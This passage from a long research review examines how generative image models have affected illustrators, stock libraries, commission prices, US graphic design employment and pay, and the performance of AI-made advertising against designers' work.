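Illustrators lost more where there were more AI images. The researchers estimate that a franchise with a figure of 0.5 would have lost about 7% more uploads than one with no AI images, and about 45% more bookmarks per picture. The bookmark result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The upload result is less certain, since a link at least that strong would appear by chance about 7.5% of the time.

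The pattern fits competition for viewers better than a general protest. But AI users choose which characters to draw, and might prefer franchises where human artists were about to lose viewers anyway. The researchers controlled for changes in a franchise's popularity by comparing its illustrations with comics about the same characters, but this comparison wouldn't account for a trend that affected only illustrations.

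The 15% of illustrators most exposed to AI tried to avoid overlapping with AI images. They used fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI posts, such as "black hair", and drew characters from slightly more franchises. Artists on the stock marketplace reacted similarly by moving into niches.

#### Whether comics are still protected

A comic needs the same character, with the same clothes and hair, in panel after panel. The 2022 version of NovelAI couldn't produce this consistency. When the researchers gave it the same prompt twice, for a character in a business suit playing a guitar, the shirt buttons and guitar parts differed between the two pictures. Such differences would spoil a comic, though they wouldn't matter in two separate illustrations.

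That protection has since weakened because newer models keep a character much more consistent across a set of pictures. They still sometimes get a character wrong, which is more likely in a long comic, but an artist can now correct the few bad panels instead of redrawing everything. A comic artist's remaining advantage is more in the story and panel arrangement than in consistent drawing. Some comics artists in the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey had already lost work to AI.

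The change also makes the study harder to repeat. Comic artists were a reasonable comparison group in 2022 because AI hardly affected them. If they are now losing viewers to AI too, comparing illustrators with them would understate the illustrators' losses.

### A market where prices could fall

Every image on the stock marketplace costs the same, whether a photographer travelled to take it or an AI user made it in a minute, and the price didn't change when AI images arrived. In most markets, sellers with almost no costs would undercut the others. Because they couldn't do that here, the competition lowers each picture's chance of selling instead.

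Before AI, 24% of new images outside the brand-name markets sold. At $1 a sale, each upload earned an artist about 24 cents on average. According to the 2026 estimates, artists working without AI had 28% fewer sales from 15% fewer images, so each image's chance of selling fell by about 15%. At the same $1 price, the average upload would now earn about 20 cents. Goldberg and Lam doubt that freer pricing would help human artists, because cheaper AI images would be even more attractive to buyers.

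*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, by Kaichen Zhang, Zixuan Yuan and Hui Xiong, examines prices on Mihuashi, a Chinese commission site where clients describe the drawing they want, give a price range and choose among the artists who express interest. The researchers used the theft of NovelAI's image generator as a natural experiment. Hackers leaked the model on 6 October 2022, three days after its launch. People in China had previously had little access to such tools, but after the leak anyone could download this one and run it for free.

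The study covers 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. It compares full-body drawings of anime characters, which NovelAI could imitate, with wallpapers, which the researchers thought it was unlikely to make well. Personal orders allow only private use of the drawing, while commercial orders let the client use it for business.

| Change relative to wallpapers | All orders | Personal orders | Commercial orders |
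|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −47% | −63% | −9% |
| Number of orders | +235% | 19 times as many | +48% |
| Total value | +76% | 7 times as much | +34% |

The paper reports that, across all orders, prices fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and total value rose by 56%. These figures are also logarithmic changes that the researchers read as percentages. They can't all be right, because a 64% fall in prices and a 121% rise in orders would have reduced total value by about 20%.

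Most of the growth came from personal orders, such as a drawing of somebody's own game character. These orders are cheaper, so their growing share pulled down the average price. A company that ordered a character drawing paid only about 9% less.

Orders rose by a larger percentage than prices fell, so clients spent more in total, which is the condition for cheaper design to preserve designers' paid hours. If the lower price caused all the growth, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.9. The same calculation for commercial orders gives about 4, which seems too high, so something besides the price probably brought in those clients.

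The total value may also differ from what artists earned. The researchers valued each order at the bottom of the client's price range, and artists completed only about a third of all orders. Among completed orders, the average value fell by 39%, the number more than tripled and the total value about doubled. Artists' hourly earnings rose only if the average drawing took more than 39% less time, because of AI or because clients asked for simpler work. The study has no data on hours worked or on which artists used AI.

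The study's main weakness is that it compares one affected category with only one other. If a popular new game had made people want character drawings that autumn, the estimate would have included the extra orders as an effect of the leak. The paper's near-zero margins of error are meaningless because the method for calculating them needs many categories. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders after it, but the data end less than five months later, when few newcomers would have had time to build a reputation.

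### Stock libraries since 2024

Goldberg and Lam's data end in 2024, and AI images have become much more common since. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that users uploaded more than 300 million AI images in three years, a total that took photographers 20 years to reach. Many of these uploads may never sell.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) tracks sales of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon up to June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of books with any sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold but revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so average revenue per selling book fell by about 54%. Books with a substantial amount of AI-written text made up a larger share of the catalogue than of sales, but their share of the top sales ranks grew. Stock libraries may have seen similar dilution, although businesses don't choose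 pictures the way readers choose novels.

Buyers may also have started to make their own pictures. Goldberg and Lam thought this less likely on the marketplace they studied, because its customers pay for images from a reputable source with clear copyright. But in early 2026 David Wadhwani, an Adobe president, told investors that "our traditional stock business saw a steeper decline than we expected", according to a forum post by Pieter12, *Adobe's AI tool is destroying its own stock photo business*. Schonauer (2026), in *Adobe's AI Tool Is Destroying Its Own Stock Photo Business*, repeats the explanation that customers were switching to Firefly, Adobe's own image model.

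Revenue at Getty Images, a rival library, fell less. StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026) puts its second-quarter revenue at $229.1 million, down 2.5% from a year earlier. Sales to large companies grew, while iStock, its cheaper online shop, and its work for agencies struggled. Getty's managers said that AI had reduced search traffic to iStock and sped up agency clients' shift to making content in-house, according to CFi.CN's *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026). They also blamed more than $100 million in costs from a cancelled merger with Shutterstock, though those costs would explain a fall in profit better than a fall in revenue. In October, the company announced a financial restructuring with up to $533 million of new investment, according to Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment*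 (2026).

These company figures don't separate the effects of AI from those of other causes, but they suggest that the expansion of 2023 and 2024 may not last. A library's AI-made pictures are useful to a business that can't easily make its own, but once the business has a good image model, it has less reason to pay for the library.

### From ready-made images to commissioned design

Designers usually buy stock images rather than sell them. When the bakery's designer looks for a croissant picture, AI gives them more to choose from at the same price, so the picture step might take less than two hours. The photographers and illustrators who supply the library lose sales. The 28% fall in sales of images made without AI therefore reflects their trade, and is weak evidence about demand for flyer design.

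Some of the extra sales in the library could still have replaced commissions for illustrators. Suppose a magazine would have paid $150 for a custom drawing but instead uses an adequate AI image under a $30 subscription. The marketplace records an additional sale, but an illustrator has lost a commission. Other extra sales may come from bloggers who would have published without a picture. Goldberg and Lam can't tell these cases apart because they have no record of what buyers would have done outside the marketplace.

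Finished flyers also can't fill a library the way pictures can, because each one needs its own name, date and address. The nearest ready-made product is a template, so template sellers face the same kind of crowding out as photographers. Neither the stock marketplace nor Pixiv records whether a client made a flyer with AI instead of hiring a designer.

Mihuashi is closer to commissioned design, and its commercial orders most resemble a business buying a flyer. Those orders grew by about half while prices barely fell, which is encouraging for designers. But the clients wanted character art, and most still needed an artist to finish the job because the models of 2022 were limited. The huge growth in personal orders may not carry over to design either, because fans can keep buying pictures of their favourite characters, while a bakery needs only as many flyers as it has events to announce.

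## Employment, pay and entry-level jobs in design

About four in five American graphic designers are employees, so data from freelance platforms and image libraries leave out most of the occupation. Government surveys, which cover employees, show that employment of graphic designers was still rising two years after image models reached the public in 2022, then fell sharply. Inflation-adjusted pay fell before that drop in employment and has been roughly flat since.

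### Graphic designers since 2020

The figures for 2020 and 2023 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and those for 2024 and 2025 from Adobe's compilation of the same survey. The last column shows pay adjusted for US consumer prices.

| Date | Employed graphic designers | Median pay | Median pay in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 201,440 | $53,380 | about $66,400 |
| May 2023 | 212,720 | $58,910 | about $62,300 |
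| May 2024 | 214,260 | about $61,300 | about $62,900 |
| May 2025 | 197,830 | $62,960 | about $63,000 |

After inflation, median pay fell by about 6% between May 2020 and May 2023, then rose by about 1% over the next two years. Image models were available for only the last year or so of the first period, and employers were adding designers at the time. The jump in consumer prices in 2021 and 2022 therefore explains the fall much better than AI does.

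Employment rose by 6% between 2020 and 2024, then fell by 16,430, or 7.7%, in a single year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the standard error of its 2023 count at 0.7%, so the fall is far too large to be due to chance alone. But the survey pools about three years of responses, so some of those jobs may have disappeared before May 2024.

The survey also leaves out self-employed people, so a designer who lost a job and went freelance counts as a loss. Data USA's *Graphic designers* has a larger count that appears to include freelancers. That count rose from 261,527 in 2018 to 278,467 in 2024, but the margin of error on the 2024 figure is about 13,000, so chance could explain much of the growth.

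Median pay can rise without any designer getting a raise. Suppose a studio has five designers who earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $90,000. If it dismisses the lowest-paid one, the median rises from $60,000 to $65,000, although the other four still earn the same.

The loss of lower-paid jobs could have raised median pay across the whole occupation. If all 16,430 lost jobs had paid less than the median, the median would have risen by roughly 4% with no raises. It rose by 2.7%. The pay figures are therefore compatible with heavy losses among junior designers, but they don't prove them.

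### Illustrators and web designers

Adobe's compilation shows very different fortunes for other design occupations.

| Occupation | Employees, May 2025 | Change in median pay after inflation, 2015–2025 | Projected change in jobs, 2024–2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and interface designers | 113,330 | +17.8% | +7.0% |
| Art directors | 53,070 | −5.8% | +4.2% |
| Graphic designers | 197,830 | −1.2% | +2.1% |
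| Fine artists, including illustrators | 11,220 | −12.1% | −1.2% |

Fine artists lost the most purchasing power of the nine creative occupations in the compilation. Their inflation-adjusted pay peaked around 2021, before image models, and then fell sharply. In the year to May 2025, their median pay fell from $60,560 to $55,490, even without adjusting for inflation. Adobe advises caution about one-year changes in such a small occupation. The pay figures also omit most illustrators because they cover only employees. The government's projections count about 26,500 fine artists in 2024, more than twice the number of employees.

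Web and interface designers had the largest gain, 17.8%, but some of it may reflect a change of category, because their 2015 figure is for the older category of web developers. The compilation doesn't include earlier employment figures for them, so it can't show whether their jobs have started to disappear as design agents have improved.

### Artists' earnings up to 2024

Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* summarises a study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* that looked for an effect of AI on artists' pay by comparing occupations according to the estimated share of their tasks that a language model could do or help with. Music directors and composers scored about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, art directors about 0.50 and dancers 0.04. If AI were pushing down artists' pay, composers' pay should have done worse than dancers'.

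In official wage data from 2017 to 2024, the estimated effect of generative AI on pay was slightly positive but too small to distinguish from zero. Employment grew modestly more slowly in 2023 in some of the occupations highly exposed to it.

Makridis also used a census survey that includes freelancers. Artists in more exposed occupations earned a little more in 2023, but the gain faded somewhat in 2024. Their total hours rose from 2022 and stayed higher, so hourly pay may have fallen if each artist was working longer.

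The study has limited relevance to illustration and design. Its scores measure what language models can do, which is a poor guide to the threat from image generators. Makridis treats design as a separate field to which the lessons from the arts may apply. The data also stop in 2024, when official figures still showed employment of graphic designers rising.

### The 200,000 lost creative jobs

*Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) popularised an estimate by the data journalist Joseph Politano that US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, roughly the period since ChatGPT's release. Almost 50,000 of those losses came in the last year. Politano, who used Bureau of Labor Statistics data, compared the decline with those of the 2001 and 2008 recessions.

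The analysis counts jobs by industry rather than occupation, so it includes an accountant at a design studio but leaves out a designer at a bank. Job losses were steepest in graphic design, broadcasting, publishing, film and sound recording. Employment of independent artists also fell, while employment in museums and performing arts grew.

Film and music probably account for most of the total. Axios (2026) reports that the wider information sector, which includes telecoms and data processing, had lost 370,000 jobs since its 2022 peak, about a third of them in film and sound recording. That is roughly 120,000 jobs, or 60% of Politano's figure if the two periods match. Axios says those industries are dealing with mergers, the end of the streaming boom and production moving out of the US.

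Design's share must be much smaller. Wilkins doesn't break down the total, but employment of graphic designers across all industries fell by 14,890 between May 2023 and May 2025. Even if all those jobs had been in the industries that Politano counted, they would make up about 7% of the 200,000. If designers had kept losing jobs at the 2024–25 rate until August 2026, their share would be about 18%. Design firms also employ people who aren't designers, so neither percentage is exact.

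The pace of the losses also doesn't fit well with AI as the main cause. The 200,000 jobs lost over four years average 50,000 a year, and the last year's loss was slightly below that. Losses didn't speed up even though image models improved greatly and far more people started using them. AI could still have become the main cause as others faded, but the total alone can't show that.

### Official projections

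The US government projects that graphic design employment, including self-employed designers, will grow by 2.1% between 2024 and 2034, from 265,900 jobs to 271,500. It projects 3.1% growth for total US employment. An earlier projection, in O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends*, was for 3% growth from 270,900 jobs in 2022. Employment in 2024 was instead 5,000 lower than in 2022.

Employment has since moved further from the projected path. If the number of self-employed designers didn't change after 2024, the loss of 16,430 employees would have left about 249,500 graphic designers in 2025. Reaching the projected 271,500 by 2034 would then require growth of about 9%. This calculation is rough because the projections and the wage survey come from different government programmes.

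According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (August 2026), generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. WageDex's *Art Director Job Outlook*, which uses these projections, puts job growth for that group at 1.5% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5% for all jobs. Art director jobs are projected to grow 4.2%, which fits the idea that people who choose and direct designs are safer than people who make them.

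These projections are weak evidence that design jobs are safe from AI. The Bureau says it is generally conservative about adjusting them for new technology, for example by waiting for convincing evidence of a lasting change. A sudden improvement in image models would therefore take years to affect the projections.

### What large employers expect

The World Economic Forum surveys employers about the jobs they expect to add or cut over the next five years. Its 2023 report classed graphic design as moderately growing, but *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* placed graphic designers just outside the ten fastest-declining roles. Creative Boom's *It's official* ranks them 11th. Employers attributed the expected decline to AI and wider access to digital technology. Interface designers were among the ten fastest-growing roles.

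The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, published on 3 December 2026, extends the expected decline to "some forms of digital and creative work". Pavithran reports in *Will your job survive the next 5 years?* that graphic designers are still on the list of shrinking roles. The sharpest change is for web developers, whose jobs employers expect to fall by 22% by 2032.

That is a loss of almost 5% a year, while the US government projected growth of less than 1% a year for web and interface designers. The two forecasts cover different jobs, since web developers mainly write code. But coding agents can now build simple sites from a prompt, making many of the design decisions as they do so. Gibson (2026), in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs*, notes that web developers are well placed to move into growing jobs such as full-stack engineering, which involves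 building both the visible and hidden parts of a site. Web designers who don't write code would find that move harder.

All of these numbers are employers' expectations. The Forum asks employers which roles will grow or shrink in their own organisations, then combines the answers with estimates of how many people do each job worldwide. The 2027 report covers more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers, an average of about 16,000 each. Companies that size may know their own plans well, but their answers don't show what is happening at two-person studios or among small clients, such as bakery owners, who have stopped hiring them.

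The 2023 report, based on a survey of employers, forecast moderate growth in design jobs, but US employment of graphic designers fell by 7% between May 2023 and May 2025. The forecast was global and the US could be an exception, but a survey that missed a fall within two years is weak evidence about 2032.

### Entry-level jobs

Employers can shrink an occupation without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. The official projection implies about 20,000 openings a year for graphic designers, but only 560 of them come from growth. The rest replace the roughly 7% of designers who leave the occupation each year. If employers stopped filling a quarter of those vacancies, the number of designers would fall by almost 5,000 a year and beginners would have about a quarter fewer openings to apply for.

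The fall in employment to May 2025 was larger than that, at 7.7%, which is about what would happen if employers had replaced nobody who left for a year. Some of the fall was probably due to dismissals, but people looking for a first job would have suffered whether employers dismissed staff or stopped replacing them.

The best recent data on young workers come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms. It sorts more than 730 occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much a language model could help with the work. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed group since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, that would add up to a fall of about 12% and a rise of about 7%. The gap was much smaller among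 workers of all ages, with employment growing by 1.1% a year in the most exposed group and 2.0% in the least exposed.

Stanford publishes separate trends for young software developers, customer service workers and home health aides, but not for designers. Designers don't automatically belong in the exposed group, because the scores measure exposure to language models. Graphic design scored zero on a similar measure in the study of Upwork contracts. On that scale, young designers would belong to the least exposed group, whose employment grew.

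The sample may also miss job losses in design because it includes only firms that used the same payroll company for the whole five years, which leaves out a small studio that closed in 2024.

Another Stanford result may be more relevant to design. Young workers' employment fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear pattern where people mostly work alongside it. A bakery owner who asks ChatGPT for a finished flyer is handing over the whole task, while a designer who uses it to try out ideas is working alongside it.

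Other studies disagree about the cause. According to Stanford's review of the research, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI cut junior employment sharply compared with other firms, while senior employment barely changed. They also found that employers removed tasks AI can do from advertisements for junior jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same gap between younger and older workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI. If AI caused the gap, it should have been largest at those firms, although staff at other firms may have been using the tools anyway.

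An August 2026 report on AI and creativity from D&AD, a British nonprofit known for its design and advertising awards, found that the industry is cutting things AI can't replace (Foley, 2026, *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost*). The training that junior jobs provide is a likely example. A junior who resizes fifty banners learns how a layout works, and a studio that gives the banners to AI may later struggle to find an art director.

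### Who gains from faster work

Designers who keep their jobs don't necessarily earn more by using AI. Daily AI use among creatives in Envato's survey rose from 49% to 58% in a year, but only about one in four reported any financial gain, according to May. Even if everyone who gained was a daily user, about a third of all respondents used AI every day without earning more.

Salaried designers have even less control than freelancers over who benefits from faster work. A freelancer who finishes a flyer sooner can try to keep the old price, but a salaried designer gets the same pay and more flyers to make. The employer keeps the savings unless it raises wages to retain staff.

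May's article is sponsored content, and Envato's parent company, Shutterstock, sells stock images and AI tools. Both are reasons to expect an emphasis on the benefits of AI, which makes the low figure for financial gains more believable. The survey may still overstate enthusiasm for AI, because people who avoid it have less reason to answer questions about it. Even so, the share of respondents who actively avoided AI rose from 3% to 8% in a year.

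### Interest rates, budgets and offshoring

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, a month before OpenAI released DALL-E 2. Higher rates make companies spend less, and design and marketing are easy to postpone. A simple comparison of employment before and after 2022 therefore can't separate the effect of higher rates from the effect of image models.

The timing is weak evidence against interest rates as the main cause of the fall in graphic design employment. Rates were at their peak from July 2023 to September 2024, yet employment of graphic designers rose slightly between May 2023 and May 2024. It fell over the following year, when rates started to come down. However, firms may respond to rates slowly, and the survey is slow to show changes in employment. For young workers in general, a Stanford study found that the gap between AI-exposed and unexposed jobs remains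 after accounting for interest rates and after excluding technology companies.

Weak spending on advertising could also cost designers work. In the Forum's 2025 survey, employers named slow economic growth as a leading reason for cutting sales and marketing staff, but for cutting graphic designers they named AI and digital access. Employers may find it easier to blame technology than a shrinking budget, however.

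Offshoring is harder to rule out. Jobs that can be done from home can often be done from another country, and Lambert and Schindler, also in Stanford's review, found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring that other researchers attribute to AI. If American design work were simply moving abroad, designers in lower-wage countries should be doing well. Seven of the 11 Bangladeshi design and media freelancers Hasan interviewed said that AI was replacing work, but the sample is too small to show whether American jobs moved abroad.

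SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, concludes that the job market as a whole is softening. It found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Its exposure scores date from 2021, however, so they don't reflect what image models have since become able to do.

Other kinds of designer provide a more direct comparison. The forecasting site Metaculus, in *What will the percent change in people employed as designers*, lists a 6.5% fall in employment across all designers and a 14% fall among merchandise displayers, who arrange shop windows and displays. Image models can do little of that work. Graphic designers make up about 36% of all designers, so if the figures cover the same year, employment among the others fell by about 6%.

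Subtracting that from the 7.7% fall among graphic designers leaves about two percentage points, or roughly 4,000 jobs, specific to graphic design. This could understate AI's effect, because other designers, such as product and fashion designers, also use image models. It could overstate the effect if something else, such as the decline of printed advertising, reduced graphic design jobs more than other design jobs. The comparison also ends in May 2025, almost a year before Images 2.0 made finished-looking flyers widely available.

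## How customers respond to AI-made advertising and graphics

An earlier example assumed that a designer's picture would bring the bakery $70 of extra business and a generated one $40. Researchers can test such assumptions by showing customers both kinds of picture and measuring how they respond. If AI-made pictures sell as well as a designer's, a client who has switched has little reason to return to the designer, but if they sell worse, the client loses sales by using the free picture.

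Most field experiments measure click-through rate, the number of clicks on an online advertisement divided by the number of times it appears.

### Clicks on AI-made pictures

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose compared beauty product advertisements made by human experts, expert advertisements altered by AI (for example, by replacing the background), and advertisements made entirely by AI. They ran the advertisements on Google's display network, which places banners on other companies' websites and apps. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, those made entirely by AI had a click-through rate up to 19% higher than the experts', while the altered ones brought no significant gain.

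According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the researchers think an image model produces less realistic results when it has to fit its changes into an existing picture. If so, designers may gain little from using AI to touch up their own work. But the best results came when AI also redesigned the product's packaging, so some of the extra clicks may have been for more attractive packaging that the company doesn't sell.

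Dataiads (2025), an advertising technology company, reports click-through rates of 3.73% for expert-made ads and 4.44% for AI-made ads, from 105,999 impressions across ten versions. If each version received a tenth of the impressions, AI's true relative gain could be between about 4% and 36%.

Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The power of generative marketing*, tested AI pictures against a stock photo in advertisements for online courses in early 2024. A marketing expert chose the photo, which showed two hands holding puzzle pieces. Software wrote a description of it, and seven image models each made one picture from that description. Nobody edited the pictures, and every advertisement used the same wording. On Meta's advertising platform, the picture by OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had a click-through rate of 0.80%, compared with 0.53% for the photo.

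But DALL-E 3 was the best of the seven models, and four of the others did worse than the photo. Together, the seven AI pictures got 708 clicks from 134,885 impressions, or 0.52%, the same as the photo's average in the two campaigns that included it. An advertiser who made one AI picture with a randomly chosen model would therefore have gained nothing on average. Testing several pictures and keeping the winner would have worked better, but testing each one took about $50 of advertising.

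The same researchers paid three freelancers $100 a picture for four Red Bull images and gave the models identical briefs. About 1,600 people each rated one image. DALL-E 3's pictures scored higher than the freelancers' on five of ten measures, including quality and creativity, but people who saw them were no more likely to say they would buy the drink. One freelancer had drawn a lime-flavoured can when the brief asked for mint. A client would normally ask for a correction, but the researchers compared only first versions.

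*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* describes a system that Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura built for choosing among AI pictures. An image model made backgrounds for an outdoor-activities company's Instagram advertisements. Two other programs predicted which pictures people would click on and which would suit the brand, and marketers vetted the designs. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports click-through rates of 0.98% for this system, 0.65% for a professional designer and 0.78% for a rival AI system that optimised only for beauty. Much of the advantage therefore came from choosing well among many pictures, which a bakery owner with only one chatbot picture can't do.

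The largest study, *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), found no average advantage for AI-made pictures. It used 4,633 advertisements that 202 advertisers ran in the summer of 2023 on Taboola, a company that places advertising on news sites. Taboola had just launched a free tool that let advertisers choose from several pictures generated by the image model Stable Diffusion 2. The researchers counted a picture as AI-made only if the advertiser used it unchanged.

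AI pictures had a higher click-through rate overall, 0.76% against 0.65% for other pictures. But among pictures that the same advertiser launched on the same day in the same campaign, AI pictures got 4% to 7% fewer clicks, depending on the method, and chance could explain a difference that small. In sales campaigns, people who clicked on an AI picture were about 18% more likely to buy, but that difference could also be due to chance.

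### Pictures that look AI-made

Exner and colleagues also tested whether viewers avoid pictures they suspect are AI-made. They asked five online workers to rate each picture from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-made). The raters were often wrong, taking about a quarter of the human-made pictures for AI and giving the AI pictures an average of only 0.49. The table shows how often people clicked on each kind as an advertisement.

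| | Looked human-made, or raters weren't sure | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made picture | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made picture | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Human-made pictures also got fewer clicks when they looked AI-made. Viewers may have disliked the idea of AI, or the pictures may have been garish or clumsy, which could both make them look artificial and put people off. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for features such as colour and sharpness, but they didn't randomly assign how artificial a picture looked, so they can't fully separate the effect of suspected AI use from the effect of quality.

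Their last estimate lets the effect of AI depend on the rating, s. Using an AI picture instead of a human-made one with the same rating changes the logarithm of the odds of a click by

0.287 − 0.518 × s

An AI picture that looks entirely human-made would get about 33% more clicks, and one that looks entirely AI-made would get about 21% fewer. The two effects cancel out at a rating of 0.55 for how AI-made a picture looks. The average AI picture was rated 0.49, close to that point, which fits the overall finding of almost no difference.

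Strong colours and visible text made raters suspect AI, while large faces suggested a human creator. Text was a reasonable clue in 2023, when models garbled words, but it is much less useful now that they can spell. Pictures from newer models can still look artificial, though. When the researchers remade 48 of the advertisements with Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, both from 2024, the new pictures looked less artificial on average but still varied widely. *AI in disguise* (Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026), a conference presentation of the same research, reached the same conclusion. None of these tests covers the flyer style that ChatGPT made familiar in 2026, which many people now recognise at a glance.

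### What a label does

When Lee and colleagues told some viewers that AI had made or edited the advertisement, the click-through rate on Google's network was about 31.5% below that of the experts' unlabelled advertisements.

The size of the label's own effect depends on how many clicks the same advertisements would have got without it. For every 10,000 views, the experts' advertisements got 373 clicks, the unlabelled ones that AI made from scratch got 444, and the labelled ones would have got about 256. The label therefore reduced clicks by about 42% if the labelled advertisements were otherwise as attractive as those unlabelled AI ones, or by 31.5% if they were only as attractive as the experts'. People also rated identical images lower when they were told that AI had made them, so the pictures can't explain the difference in ratings.

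Other experiments found smaller effects or none. MediaScience, an advertising research company, showed 900 Americans video advertisements with one of four AI labels or no label. According to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*, no label reduced the main measures of how well the advertisement or brand did. MediaScience ran the test with its own AI video business, which benefits if labels are harmless. With about 180 people per group, the test could have missed a modest drop in these measures.

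Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee of the University of Mississippi ran two experiments on emotional video advertisements. Disclosing the use of AI could make the ads seem eerier and less effective, but less so when viewers could see why AI suited the campaign (Nordqvist, 2026, *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work*). Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) studied news rather than advertising in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*. They showed 2,870 British adults an article with either a real photo or a matching AI image, which was sometimes labelled. Demand for the outlet's newsletter barely changed, and many people couldn't remember afterwards where the picture came from.

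The type of decision may explain some of the disagreement. Somebody scrolling past a banner needs only a small reason not to click, while a participant in a video test watches the advertisement anyway. The 31.5% figure also comes from one campaign for one kind of product. Even so, MediaPost's *IAB* (2026) reports that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, used the figure in August 2026 to argue against labels on advertising that poses no risk of deceiving anyone.

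People also express a strong dislike of AI advertising. In a Harris Poll, 73% of consumers said they would be less likely to trust an advertisement they suspected was AI-generated, according to *Poll finds AI labels can undercut trust in advertising* (2026). But consumers seldom learn which advertisements are AI-generated. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting AI-made media, flagged 3,379 Facebook and Instagram advertising files from 509 brands, and only two of them disclosed the use of AI. Detection software makes mistakes, but these could hardly explain nearly all of the missing labels.

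AI disclosure labels may become more common because the EU, India, China and New York now require them on some advertisements, according to Rijo's *AI disclosure label* (2026). New York's law focuses on AI-made people ("synthetic performers"), so a flyer with a generated croissant probably doesn't need a label there.

### A national campaign, a local flyer and a logo

Researchers at Syracuse University and market research company Ipsos tested whole advertisements for ten large brands, including Cheerios and Visa. For each brand, they took a human-made advertisement from before 2021 and had an AI system make another from the same brief, from idea to finished version. They showed the advertisements to 3,000 Americans. On measures that Ipsos uses to predict short-term sales, the human-made ones scored 11 points above its benchmark and the AI-made ones five points below, according to Syracuse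 University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026).

The human-made advertisements probably scored higher because they had better ideas or better execution. Suspicion of AI can't explain the gap, because only 13% of viewers were at least somewhat confident that AI had made the AI advertisements, and the same share thought so of the human-made ones. The human-made advertisements also scored well above the benchmark, so the AI ones were compared with unusually good work. An average advertisement would have outscored the AI ones by only five points.

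AI did best with simple, product-focused briefs and was weaker at storytelling and emotion. A flyer announcing free coffee on Saturday needs only a simple brief, so the national result may understate how well AI would do for a bakery. On Taboola, small and inexperienced advertisers also gained more from AI pictures than large ones did.

However, none of these studies tests a flyer, a logo or a page layout. The closest is *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), which tests advertisements that combine a picture and copy. The researchers recruited 2,234 people online and paired each with another person or with an AI agent that could write copy and choose or generate pictures. The teams made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and the researchers ran them on the social network X for about 5 million impressions.

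In one experiment, people working with AI produced 50% more advertisements each than people working in human pairs. Their ads had better copy, but the human pairs' ads had better pictures, and overall the two groups' ads did about equally well on X. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment doesn't show how AI would compare with a professional designer.

A client's choice also depends on how many people will see the work. Suppose an online advertisement with a free AI picture has a click-through rate of 0.65%, each click earns the business $1, and a designer's picture would attract 10% more clicks. The designer's picture would then earn an extra $0.65 per 1,000 views, before subtracting the designer's fee.

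| Number of views | Extra profit from the designer's picture |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $1.30 |
| 77,000 | $50 |
| 10 million | $6,500 |

A designer who charges $50 for the picture is worth hiring only above about 77,000 views. A national brand easily gets that many, but a bakery with a few hundred flyers is well below the threshold, even if each flyer earns far more than an online view. Experiments that found designers' work slightly better therefore wouldn't give a local business a reason to pay for it. The calculation leaves out customers who know the owner and object to AI, as some did to the 2026 flyers.

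Clicks are a poor test of a logo, because customers see it for years and rarely decide anything the first time. A logo's main purpose is to distinguish the business from its competitors, so looking like others is a more serious fault in a logo than in an advertisement, which might only lose a few clicks.

### When competitors use the same tools

Daviet and Nishimura tested their system again 18 months later, during a busy booking season. The AI pictures had a click-through rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign, so AI's relative advantage had shrunk from 51% to 4%. The researchers hadn't retrained the system in the meantime, and the human designs were new. The season could also explain some of the change, because people who are ready to book a trip may click on almost any picture.

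AI-made advertisements could also lose some of their advantage if they resemble one another. In Ju and Aral's experiment, teams with an AI agent made advertisements that were more alike than those by human pairs, except when the teams concentrated on the task while talking to the agent.

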